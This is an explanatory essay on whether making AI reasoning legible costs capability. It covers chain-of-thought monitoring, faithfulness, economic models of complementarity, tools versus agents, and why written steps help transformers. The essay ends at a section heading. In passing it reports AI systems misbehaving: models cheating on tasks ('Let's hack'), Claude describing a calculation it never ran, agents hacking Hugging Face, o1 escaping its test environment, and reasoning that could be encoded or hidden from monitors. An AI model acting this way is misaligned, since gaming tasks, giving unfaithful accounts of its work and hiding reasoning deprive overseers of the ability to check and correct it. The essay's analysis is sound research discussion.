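# Whether legibility and capability are complements or substitutes in AI systems

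## What legibility and capability are, and what would make them complements

Some researchers hold that an AI system whose reasoning people can read and check will be weaker than one without that requirement, so people must give up some control over AI to make it more capable. Others hold that readable, auditable reasoning makes systems more reliable, easier to debug and quicker to improve, so legibility and capability rise together.

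Capability is how well a system performs a task for a given amount of data, computation and time. Legibility is how well a person or a weaker model can follow a system's reasoning or output and spot its errors. Control is people's ability to foresee, check, correct or stop what a system does. Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and some of it depends on how those models compute.

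### How a language model works through a problem

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every list using the lists for earlier tokens. From the last layer's output, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. One trip through the stack is a forward pass. Because the stack has a fixed number of layers, a single pass can do only a limited number of calculations that build on one another. Researchers call this limit the model's depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that even the leading models cannot solve a complex problem in a single pass.

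Models usually get around the limit with a chain of thought, the text they write as intermediate steps before an answer. Each token a model writes becomes input for the next pass, so a result computed in the late layers can return to the early ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that information has no other route from later layers back to earlier ones in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading systems. They conclude that a model has to use the text as working memory on tasks with enough consecutive steps. Other designs reduce this dependence on text through latent reasoning, which keeps the intermediate steps in the network's internal numbers. Recurrent depth does this by passing a token's numbers through the same layers several times before the model writes any text.

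Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of human writing. They then train reasoning models further, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training adjusts the network to make the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. This is outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final answer, whereas process supervision gives feedback on each step. Under pure outcome supervision, the reward does not depend on whether a person can read the steps. The steps still tend to be readable, which Korbak and colleagues attribute to language habits the model learned from human writing. They warn that much more reinforcement learning could erode those habits.

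### Readable, checkable, faithful

Researchers define legibility differently. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use it to mean readability, or whether a person with the user's language skills can follow the text. They have a language model grade each chain of thought from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Reasoning that is confused and tries wrong approaches can still earn a 4. On hard benchmark questions that the models answered correctly, five reasoning models from 2025 averaged between 97% and almost 100% of the maximum score.

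*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "legibility" to mean something closer to checkability, which is only whether a checker accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. The paper defines it with two conditions, in which x is a problem, π(x) is the solution a model (the prover) gives, and v is the verdict of a checker (the verifier), with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject".

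- Completeness: for every x, the solution π(x) is correct and v = 1.
- Soundness: for every x, and for every prover of the same model family, including one that sets out to deceive, v = 0 whenever the solution is wrong.

No real checker meets either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues work with approximate versions. Their definition of completeness includes some capability, since it requires the prover to be right. To measure how much capability is lost to legibility, one therefore has to record how often the system is right separately from how well the checker sorts right answers from wrong ones.

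A third property, faithfulness, is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Each of the three can occur without the other two.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes, no human could digest the proof, but a small program called the kernel can test every step against the axioms of logic. The code also doesn't record how Claude found the argument. A mathematician can therefore be sure of the result without understanding the proof or how it was found.

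Text can be readable without being faithful or checkable. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares what Claude writes with what it computes, using tools that trace activity inside the network. When asked for a cosine it can't easily calculate, Claude sometimes says it has run the calculation even though the tools show no sign of one. Anyone can understand that statement, but it is unfaithful and includes no working to check.

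Written reasoning can be faithful without being readable. When Claude solves a problem that needs the square root of 0.64, its written working matches what happens inside the network, which represents the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. If someone encoded that working in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, it would still be a true record, but no reader could follow or check it unaided. Emmons and colleagues scrambled chains of thought in this way to test their grader, and the readability scores collapsed as expected.

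Text is most likely to mislead when it is readable and checkable but unfaithful. To add 36 and 59, Claude runs two paths in parallel, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The explanation is clear, and a reader can use it to confirm the sum, but the network did not use that method. This hardly matters to someone who only wants the sum, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to predict what the system will do with a different problem.

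Some researchers conflate readability with faithfulness. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), but these samples are small.

### How legibility serves control, and where it falls short

People must notice a problem before they can correct or stop it, and legibility helps them notice. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, attributes many of the risks of AI to the opacity of the networks. He argues that developers who cannot see how a model works cannot predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. A model's written reasoning gives them a partial view of how it works. Korbak and colleagues collect cases in which models that were cheating on a task said so in their chains of thought,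 even using the words "Let's hack".

Monitorability is how well an observer can infer properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning, its actions or both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests it in 24 environments. In almost every one, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs.

Jones (2026), in a lecture at Gresham College, goes further, claiming that people cannot control or govern a system they cannot read. That seems too strong, because the same lecture lists ways to contain systems that nobody fully understands, such as filtering their inputs and outputs and keeping people involved in decisions. An operator can also shut off a machine without knowing how it works. Without legibility, the operator loses mainly the ability to foresee trouble and to know which part to correct.

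Legibility does not guarantee control either. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, and readability is only one of them. The model must write a chain of thought and need it for complex reasoning; the text must be in readable human language; it must be faithful; the monitor must catch the harmful behaviour; and reading the text must improve on watching the actions alone. Korbak and colleagues add that some dangerous acts may need little reasoning, and that a model can do the incriminating reasoning internally while the text looks harmless.

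Legible reasoning also helps only if someone is reading it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring was not running at the time. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that the monitoring would probably have caught the activity.

### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Loosely, two properties are complements if they improve together, and substitutes if gaining one means giving up the other. People often mean different things when they ask whether legibility and capability are complements or substitutes, because the question can be about what is possible with a fixed budget, about progress over time, or about value.

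**Does the frontier slope down?** With data, computation and time fixed, each level of legibility has a highest capability that a developer could reach. These maxima form a frontier, and if it slopes down, more legibility means less capability. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, argues that it does, because guaranteed behaviour rules out the full power of computation. The forum post *Limits to legibility* reaches the same conclusion from the claim that a Go master who plays only the moves he can best justify becomes a weaker player. Kirchner and colleagues measured one such loss, the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to produce solutions that are checkable as well as correct. Hashim reports a fear among researchers that competition will push companies along the frontier toward better performance and less readable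 reasoning.

Making a system more legible can also take more computation. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can come close to the capability of a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The extra computation is a monitorability tax. A developer with computation to spare may therefore see hardly any trade-off between legibility and capability, while a developer with little to spare sees a steep one. This makes a claim about the frontier hard to interpret unless it specifies which resources are held fixed.

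Comparing one released model with the next does not establish the slope of the frontier. GPT-6 Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it was less monitorable than its predecessor, but the two models also differ in many other ways. Cases where legibility and capability rise together do not establish the slope either. When models began to write out their steps, they became more capable and put more of their computation into readable text, but this could have happened because earlier systems were well inside the frontier and had room to improve on both.

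**Does legibility help developers build better systems over time?** A frontier shows only what is possible at one time. Developers spend much of their effort looking for faults, and they may find them sooner in a system they can read, so a legible design that starts out less capable could catch up. One way to get this benefit is decomposition, which splits a task into parts that are solved and checked separately, so that developers can trace a failure to a part. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* discusses a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before release that something was off, and Goodfire suggests that better tools for reading the network might have let them find the cause. Goodfire sells such tools, and the benefit it describes is hypothetical. Korbak and colleagues report that developers have actually noticed faulty tests by reading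 chains of thought, for instance tests affected by a bug in the software around the model.

This benefit can shrink if developers penalise content they read in the chain of thought during training, because the model can learn to stop writing that content while keeping the behaviour. The text then becomes less faithful, and developers find less the next time they read it.

**Does legibility become more valuable as capability rises?** This is the economists' sense of complements: more of one raises the benefit from more of the other. With substitutes, more of one lowers it. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, mention steel plants and railways in a developing country. Each new steel plant is worth more if there are railways to carry the steel, and each new railway is worth more if there is steel to carry. For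 a value function f and two inputs that can each be low or high, the condition is

f(high, high) + f(low, low) ≥ f(high, low) + f(low, high).

Rearranged, it means that raising the first input increases f at least as much when the second is high as when it is low. Economists call such a function supermodular. A theorem by Topkis shows that a smooth f is supermodular exactly when its cross-derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is zero or positive everywhere.

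The railway case also shows why the answers can differ. A government with a fixed budget must build fewer steel plants if it builds more track, so its frontier slopes down, yet steel and railways are complements. Similarly, making a system more legible could reduce its capability at any given budget, and legibility could still be worth more in a capable system than in a weak one. Evidence of that reduction therefore does not refute the claim that the two are complements in value, and proof that legibility matters more in powerful systems would not show that it can be added without losing capability.

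### An invented example

Take two invented systems that answer the same questions. System A is right 80% of the time, and a checker catches half of its errors. System B is right only 76% of the time, but its working is easier to follow and the checker catches 90% of its errors. Count a correct answer as worth 1, a caught error as worth 0 and an uncaught error as a loss of L. Out of 100 answers, A lets 10 errors through and B lets 2.4 through. The average value per answer is then

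A: 0.80 − 0.10L

B: 0.76 − 0.024L

B is better once 0.076L exceeds 0.04, which happens when L exceeds about 0.53. So the less accurate system is the better choice even when an uncaught error does only a little over half as much harm as a correct answer does good. A is better when errors are nearly harmless, as with film suggestions. B's advantage grows quickly as L rises. A does more harm than good once L passes 8, but B doesn't until L passes about 32.

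In general, let c be accuracy and d the share of errors that the checker catches. Then

V = c − L(1 − c)(1 − d).

A small improvement in checking adds value at the rate L(1 − c), the stakes times the error rate. This rate falls as c rises, because a more accurate system leaves the checker fewer errors to catch. The cross-derivative ∂²V/∂c∂d = −L is negative, so with fixed stakes, accuracy and checking are substitutes in the economists' sense, even though B may well beat A. Any advantage the legible system has at today's level of accuracy should shrink as accuracy improves, as long as the work stays the same.

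The work may not stay the same, since people tend to hand weightier jobs to systems that make fewer mistakes. Let L grow with c, and write L′ for the rate at which it grows. The cross-derivative becomes L′(1 − c) − L, and this is positive only when

L′/L > 1/(1 − c).

At c = 0.8 the right-hand side is 5, so the stakes must rise by more than 5% for each percentage point of accuracy. The threshold is 10% at c = 0.9 and 100% at c = 0.99. Checking becomes more valuable only if the total harm at risk, which is the number of errors times the harm from each, rises as the system improves. When accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the number of errors halves, so the harm from each error has to more than double.

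OpenAI expects a change in this direction. It writes that accepting a monitorability tax may become necessary as models improve and move into higher-stakes settings. Whether the stakes rise fast enough depends on what people delegate. They probably rise more than fast enough for an assistant that drafts emails this year and moves money next year, but they do not for a transcription system that does the same job with fewer errors each year.

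Legibility and capability can also be complements at fixed stakes, because people can decline to use a bad system. If L is 20, a system with 60% accuracy is not worth using whether the checker catches 50% or 90% of its errors. At 80% accuracy, the system is still not worth using if the checker catches 50% of errors, but it is worth 0.40 per answer if the checker catches 90%. In this range, improving either accuracy or checking adds value only if the other is already good. This may be roughly what people mean when they call legibility a condition for using AI in medicine or in running a power grid.

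The formula does not account for false alarms. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of B's correct answers and none of A's, B is worth 0.722 − 0.024L, and the stakes at which B overtakes A roughly double, to about 1.03. The formula also assumes that errors are honest mistakes. d would be lower for a system that tries to get errors past the checker, which is why Kirchner and colleagues include deceptive provers in their definition of soundness.

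The sign of the cross-derivative also depends on the scale used to measure value. Milgrom and Roberts call supermodularity a cardinal concept and give the example of a patent race whose payoffs are supermodular only after taking logarithms. Chambers and Echenique recount that several economists, including Samuelson, rejected this test of complementarity for that reason. The result in the invented example depends on the scale too. An engineer who cares only about uncaught errors, and measures reliability in factors of ten, would score a system by −log[(1 − c)(1 − d)], which equals −log(1 − c) − log(1 − d). Its cross-derivative is zero, so on this scale accuracy and checking are neither complements nor substitutes. For a hospital or a bank that pays for its errors in money, over many thousands of answers, the plain scale is the natural one, and the cross-derivative is still −L.

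## The argument that a legibility requirement must cost capability

People who think that the frontier slopes down often rely on an argument about restricted choice. It applies to any kind of AI system and has three premises:

1. A legibility requirement restricts the set of systems that developers may use.
2. The best system for the task probably lies outside the restricted set.
3. Training finds the best system in whatever set the developers allow.

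If all three premises are true, the legibility requirement probably reduces capability. Each premise holds for only some tasks, and the one about training is the weakest.

### What the requirement rules out

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) formalize the argument in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They study classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as scans with and without signs of disease. They don't define interpretability, the field's usual word for legibility, and assume only that someone can judge whether each classifier has it. Let H be the set of all classifiers under consideration and H_I the set of interpretable ones in H. Since H_I is part of H, it follows without any experiment that the lowest error available in H_I cannot be smaller than the lowest error available in H.

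A legibility requirement reduces capability only if it rules out a system that developers would otherwise have used, and some requirements don't. A developer who attaches an explanation tool to a finished model keeps the model and its accuracy, though the explanations may be unreliable, a concern that *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) raises. Other requirements restrict only how a model is written. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the same classifier can have many representations, some obscure and some easy to read. A rule against the obscure ones may leave a readable version that gives the same answer to every input.

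### Where the best system lies

Even when a legibility requirement rules out some systems, it follows mathematically only that the best legible system is no better than the best system overall, and the two could be equally good. According to *Disciplining Deliberation*, the trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

The usual argument that requiring legibility reduces capability is that people can follow only a tiny share of all possible systems, so the best one is unlikely to be among them. But a task may have many models of nearly equal accuracy, some of them legible, and a developer needs only one of those. The argument also assumes that legibility is unrelated to accuracy. For calculating tax, the two are related, because people wrote the tax rules and a system that follows them step by step is both legible and correct. The assumption is much more plausible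 for a task like recognising a friend's face, because nobody can write down the rules for doing it.

### What training finds

Training has a limited number of examples and limited time to search. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides a trained model's error into three parts. Approximation error is the gap between the best model in the allowed set and the best possible predictor. Statistical error arises because training compares models on a finite sample, where a worse model can look better by luck. Optimisation error is the gap between the model the search returns and the one that fits the sample best.

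The argument about restricted choice covers only approximation error, which a restriction can't reduce. Restricting the set of models can still reduce statistical error, because a smaller set usually contains fewer models that fit the sample by luck.

Suppose for now that the search is perfect, and consider two hypothetical systems. The unrestricted system has 2% error from the limits of what its set of models can represent and 10% from having too little data to identify the best model in that set, for a total of 12%. The restricted system has 5% and 4%, for a total of 9%. It is more accurate, even though the best model in its set is worse.

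More data reverses the order. If the second part of the error falls with the square root of the amount of data, then four times the data halves it:

| Amount of data | Unrestricted system | Restricted system |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% + 10% = 12% | 5% + 4% = 9% |
| 4 times | 2% + 5% = 7% | 5% + 2% = 7% |
| 25 times | 2% + 2% = 4% | 5% + 0.8% = 5.8% |
| 100 times | 2% + 1% = 3% | 5% + 0.4% = 5.4% |

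The two systems tie when the data have grown by a factor of ((10 − 4)/(5 − 2))² = 4. The numerator is the 6 points by which the restriction initially reduces error from limited data, and the denominator is the 3 points it adds to long-run error. Because the ratio is squared, a small change in the added long-run error moves the tie a long way. If the restricted system's long-run error were 3% instead of 5%, the tie would come at 36 times the data. If the restriction added no long-run error, the unrestricted system would never overtake the restricted one.

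The square root comes from a standard guarantee in learning theory. For m training examples, Dziugaite and colleagues bound the largest gap between a classifier's error on the sample and its true error by a quantity that grows roughly as √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the allowed classifiers can label in every possible way. When m is far larger than d, restricting the allowed classifiers barely reduces this bound, so almost nothing offsets any accuracy lost because the restricted set can represent less. With a moderate amount of data, the restriction may reduce accuracy, make no difference or improve it.

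The guarantee is only an upper bound, and the actual error may be well below it. If the unrestricted set contains a nearly perfect model, its statistical error can fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data, which is faster than in inverse proportion to the square root. If that happened in the example, the tie would come at only about 1.6 times the data.

Modern neural networks raise a bigger doubt. The classical trade-off suggests that some are too large to learn, yet *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that they need not make large errors on new data. Jiao and colleagues describe analyses that limit the size of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of counting them. These can give meaningful guarantees even when a network has more weights than training examples. An unrestricted network may therefore start with much less statistical error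 than the invented 10%, so a legibility requirement would have less error to reduce.

Imperfect search can also count against legibility. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. A person could read such a rule, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient program can reliably find one that fits the data, even when a perfect one exists. Any such rule can also be written as one long list of conditions, each reading "u or v or w". A program can learn this version efficiently, but with 100 yes-or-no inputs it has 8 million possible conditions to consider, and few people could make sense of the result. The readable form takes far more computation to find, though it needs less data. Its data requirement grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the long form's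 grows with the cube of that number.

### Why built-in structure can help early and lose later

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a similar reversal across 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helped for a while, but then progress levelled off and more general methods overtook these systems by using far more computation. In 1997, a chess program using massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Go followed a similar course about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

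Human knowledge corresponds to the restriction in the two-part example. It rules out many bad systems, which helps when data are scarce, but also some excellent ones, which matters once data are plentiful. Sutton writes about computation, but more computation often brings more data, as when a Go program creates its own examples by playing against itself. Sutton also gives two reasons that the example leaves out. Building in knowledge takes time away from work on general methods, and the built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale up.

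Built-in structure does not always perform worse, however. Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, but experiments on molecules suggest otherwise. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, explain that a standard network must in effect relearn the same physical pattern in many orientations, while a network with the symmetry built in does not have to.

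Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, compared four network designs on a set of 34 million molecules. Error fell as a power of the computation used, and it fell faster in designs with more of the symmetry built in, so their advantage grew with computation. For example, if error fell as computation to the power −0.2 in one design and −0.3 in another, each thousandfold increase in computation would double the ratio between their errors. Penalizing a network for breaking the symmetry, instead of building the symmetry in, did not seem to bring the same benefit. The largest models had to fit on a single processor, so the trend could change at much larger scales.

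*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) found a steadier advantage for the model with built-in symmetry, which was ahead by a similar factor at every computing budget tested. Neither set of results shows the crossing that Sutton's account would predict, probably because the restriction is true of the task. Every correct model of a molecule respects rotation, so the restriction rules out only incorrect models.

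These results show that a restriction's effect on capability depends on whether it excludes any good systems. Requiring every step of a proof to be valid excludes no correct proof, but requiring the whole proof to be short enough for a person to follow may exclude the only proof that anyone can find. The results don't show that requiring legibility leaves capability intact, because networks with built-in symmetry are not necessarily easier to read.

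Sutton's argument is about structure that people design and build into AI systems. Language models' readable reasoning came from training on human text, the kind of general learning that Sutton recommends, so *The Bitter Lesson* gives no reason to think that a model is weaker because people can read its reasoning. That reasoning may not stay readable, however. If further training favours steps that work better but that nobody can follow, developers who insist on readable steps will then be imposing a restriction, and Sutton's argument will apply to it.

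A system can also be legible without containing much human knowledge. A chess program that relies on search may have little human understanding of the game built into it, yet it can print the line of play that led to its chosen move.

### Agents, tools and services

An economic form of the dispute bears more directly on control. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who proposed that AI should take the form of tools. A tool AI works out an answer, such as a route in Google Maps, and shows it to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent AI carries out the action itself. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and more intelligent.

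The argument that legibility makes a system less useful is partly about speed. If human oversight takes up half the time of each trading decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the overall speed. Oversight also slows the work by a larger factor as the machine gets faster. If a machine spends an hour on a task and a person spends another hour approving the result, removing the person makes the work twice as fast. If the machine needs only six minutes and approval still takes an hour, removing the person makes the work eleven times as fast.

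People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", humans and programs play as a team. Gwern writes that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, more and more victories came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit.

The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can choose which examples to study, how long to compute and what to try next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern adds a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools, since an agent can choose to only answer questions, as a tool does. The proof has the same gap as the argument about restricted choice, because an agent has to learn when acting doesn't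 help. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes enough data for that. Gwern also grants that agents can take much more computation to train, and expects their advantage to grow with data and hardware, much as the unrestricted system's does in the two-part example.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that a collection of bounded services could match a general agent. Each service would have a limited task, and some would develop new services, so the collection could come to cover any task. A single agent designing a machine, for example, would still have to interpret the request and then draft, simulate and score designs, even if these steps were hidden inside one opaque system. If separate components handle the steps, developers can test and reuse each component and have independent systems check it for faults. The components may still be opaque networks, so the legibility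 Drexler has in mind is mostly in how the work is divided and what passes between components.

Drexler responds to the problem of speed by arguing that people can oversee a process without being part of it. They can set its objectives and judge its results, or watch it and step in if something looks wrong, while the machines carry on. In the six-minute task, a person who reads the record as the work proceeds need not add an hour to it. Drexler concedes that trading and missile defence favour direct machine control because a fast response is crucial. He expects people to keep control of strategic decisions, because they have more time for those and because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

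This works only if people can act on what they see before the harm is done. Gwern cites Knight Capital, a trading firm, to show how hard it can be to find a fault and intervene before losses mount. Legibility can shorten the search for the fault, but the person may still be too slow. It is also unclear whether services would perform as well as an agent. Drexler argues mainly from ordinary engineering practice, and acknowledges the criticism that separate systems could be expensive to develop. Experiments on splitting tasks are a better guide to what separation loses or gains.

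Later developments support parts of both positions. Gwern was right about demand. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are trying to turn their models into agents because users want agents and it makes business sense. It also argues that training for effectiveness makes models more agent-like, and cites a case where OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

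The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models gain broad knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing their examples or acting on anything, so a good deal of intelligence seems to come from a method that suits tools. But the text is full of people making and carrying out plans, and a model that learns to predict it also learns to imitate them. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do this.

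Drexler expected broad systems to consist of narrower ones, for example a vision component joined to a planning component. A single language model can now translate, write code and plan, which weakens his argument that it would be needlessly hard to fit such varied abilities into one system. His picture better fits the software around the model. Agents commonly call separate tools and programs, and developers can limit which ones an agent may use and log every call.

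Current agents also show that a system can act on its own and still leave a record people can read. OpenAI thinks monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face hack, and that monitoring did not require anyone to approve every step in advance. This supports Drexler's view that oversight can happen outside the loop. But the monitoring was not running, and Gwern had warned that people check an AI's work less as they come to trust it.

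## Written reasoning steps: what they add and whether they must be readable

Language models do better on many tasks when they write a chain of thought, which is usually the record that a monitor reads. People who see legibility and capability as complements often give this as their main example, but it only partly supports their view, because a model could gain from writing steps even if nobody could read them. The readability would then be a by-product of how the model learned to write.

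### Why writing steps makes a model more capable

Suppose that five cups stand in the order A B C D E and that someone gives four instructions for moving them.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Swap the first and second cups | B A C D E |
| 2. Move the last cup to the front | E B A C D |
| 3. Swap the second and fifth cups | E D A C B |
| 4. Reverse the first three cups | A D E C B |

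Each new order depends only on the previous order and one instruction, so a model that writes the orders down makes one easy update at a time, using all its layers for each.

A model that must name the first cup immediately has to combine all the instructions in a single forward pass. Their order matters, since carrying out instruction 2 before instruction 1 gives A E B C D instead of E B A C D. The model therefore can't just count how often each instruction occurs. It can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Sixty-four instructions take six rounds, and a thousand take about ten. Each round uses up layers, so the model fails if the list is long enough. Some tasks avoid this problem because order doesn't matter. For example, a network can find where a clock hand points after a hundred turns by adding up all the turns at once.

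Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers to track five shuffled items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five possibilities. With written steps, the models solved the task. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, Li and colleagues trained other models on the same intermediate results. These models predicted the running order at each point in the input, but their predictions were not fed back in, and they still could not do the task well. The benefit on this task therefore came from being able to build on a written result.

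Models with more layers can follow more moves in one pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a similar puzzle with 60 possible states. Two-layer models followed about 8 moves, four-layer models about 30 and eight-layer models about 110. The number of moves nearly quadrupled each time the number of layers doubled, but each model still had a limit.

The same difficulty arises in school mathematics. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. They proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer all such problems directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer of constant size with four or five layers can solve them if it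 writes out its steps. In their experiments, three-layer models that wrote steps were almost perfect, while models of up to five layers that answered directly typically failed. The steps were in ordinary mathematical notation, so using a format people can read did not prevent the models from solving these problems.

How much power a model gains depends on how many steps it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for inputs of growing length n:

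- **About log n steps** add little. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly ten steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which so few would help.
- **About n steps** let a transformer imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The cup puzzle is a machine of this kind with 120 states, one for each possible order.
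- **About n² steps**, or a million for the same input, are enough to decide whether one point in a network of one-way roads can be reached from another.
- **Any polynomial number of steps** lets transformers solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for so many steps is probably impractical. Their results also concern what a transformer could do with the right weights, and training may not find those weights. He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write down only some of the intermediate states, so that each written step had to cover several moves. All of these models did no better than chance, even though four layers are deep enough to combine a few moves. Only the models that wrote down every state learned the task.

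### Which tasks benefit

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out reasoning steps helped a great deal in mathematics and formal logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad exam covering school and professional subjects, models did almost as well by answering directly, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

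Liu and colleagues, in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether writing out reasoning steps can make models perform worse. They chose tasks on which people do worse when they reason in words, such as recognising faces or learning the pattern in strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar. Models also did worse with written reasoning on some of these tasks. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored about 36 percentage points below GPT-4o.

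These figures are out of date, because models have changed a great deal since 2024. The gains in mathematics and logic make sense if written steps mainly supply depth, since such problems often require many operations that build on one another. Depth doesn't explain the losses. A model that puts its impressions into words may settle on a simple rule that fits the examples badly, as people seem to do.

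More recent tests of reasoning models also show large gains in mathematics from written reasoning. He et al. let four models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters finish their chains of thought, then replaced each chain with uninformative text and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on a harder competition, the 2024 AIME.

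Without their chains of thought, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most. The share of problems that needed a chain hardly changed with size. Larger models could solve more problems without a chain, but they also used their chains to solve problems that the smaller models could not solve at all. The test may exaggerate the need for a chain somewhat, since reasoning models are rarely trained to answer hard problems without one.

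Some tasks need no written reasoning. Jev, a model introduced in September 2026, answers in a single pass, and its makers intend it for jobs such as classifying text, routing requests and extracting information. If one pass is enough, written steps add time and cost but no accuracy. A developer who makes such a model write out its reasoning does so only for the reader's benefit, and the text may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

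### What the steps have to contain

Researchers have tested whether the content of the steps matters by replacing them with meaningless filler of the same length. Li and colleagues point to an early experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning and did no better than when it answered directly. Later experiments found that filler can recover some of the gains from reasoning. According to He and colleagues, the two findings are compatible because filler gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but no intermediate results to build on. Filler can therefore help with the clock hand but not with a long list of cup instructions.

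He and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach. If someone replaces a model's chain with text that does not depend on what the chain contained, then

accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with the chain − ceiling.

The inequality holds however the model was trained. In the puzzle with 60 states, the ceiling on accuracy for long lists is almost exactly the 1.7% expected from guessing. Small models that wrote their steps got every answer right on lists of up to 128 moves. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the steps, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%. The models still depended on the steps after further reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers.

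Larger models behaved the same way on a plain-language version of the puzzle, though they were much worse at it. Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four moves and 29% after eight. With filler in place of its reasoning, it was right at most 3% of the time.

The written steps must contain the necessary information, but He and colleagues say explicitly that their theorems do not require them to be readable. In the cups example, there are 120 possible orders, and a model could give each one its own symbol. It would then write one token per step instead of five, and the chain would work just as well for any person or model that knew the code, though nobody else could follow it. Training that rewards short reasoning could even favor such a code.

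The argument from depth thus explains why a standard transformer has to write out its intermediate results on long serial problems, but it gives no reason to expect the text to stay in a language that people understand, which monitors also need.

### Training on reasoning from a different problem

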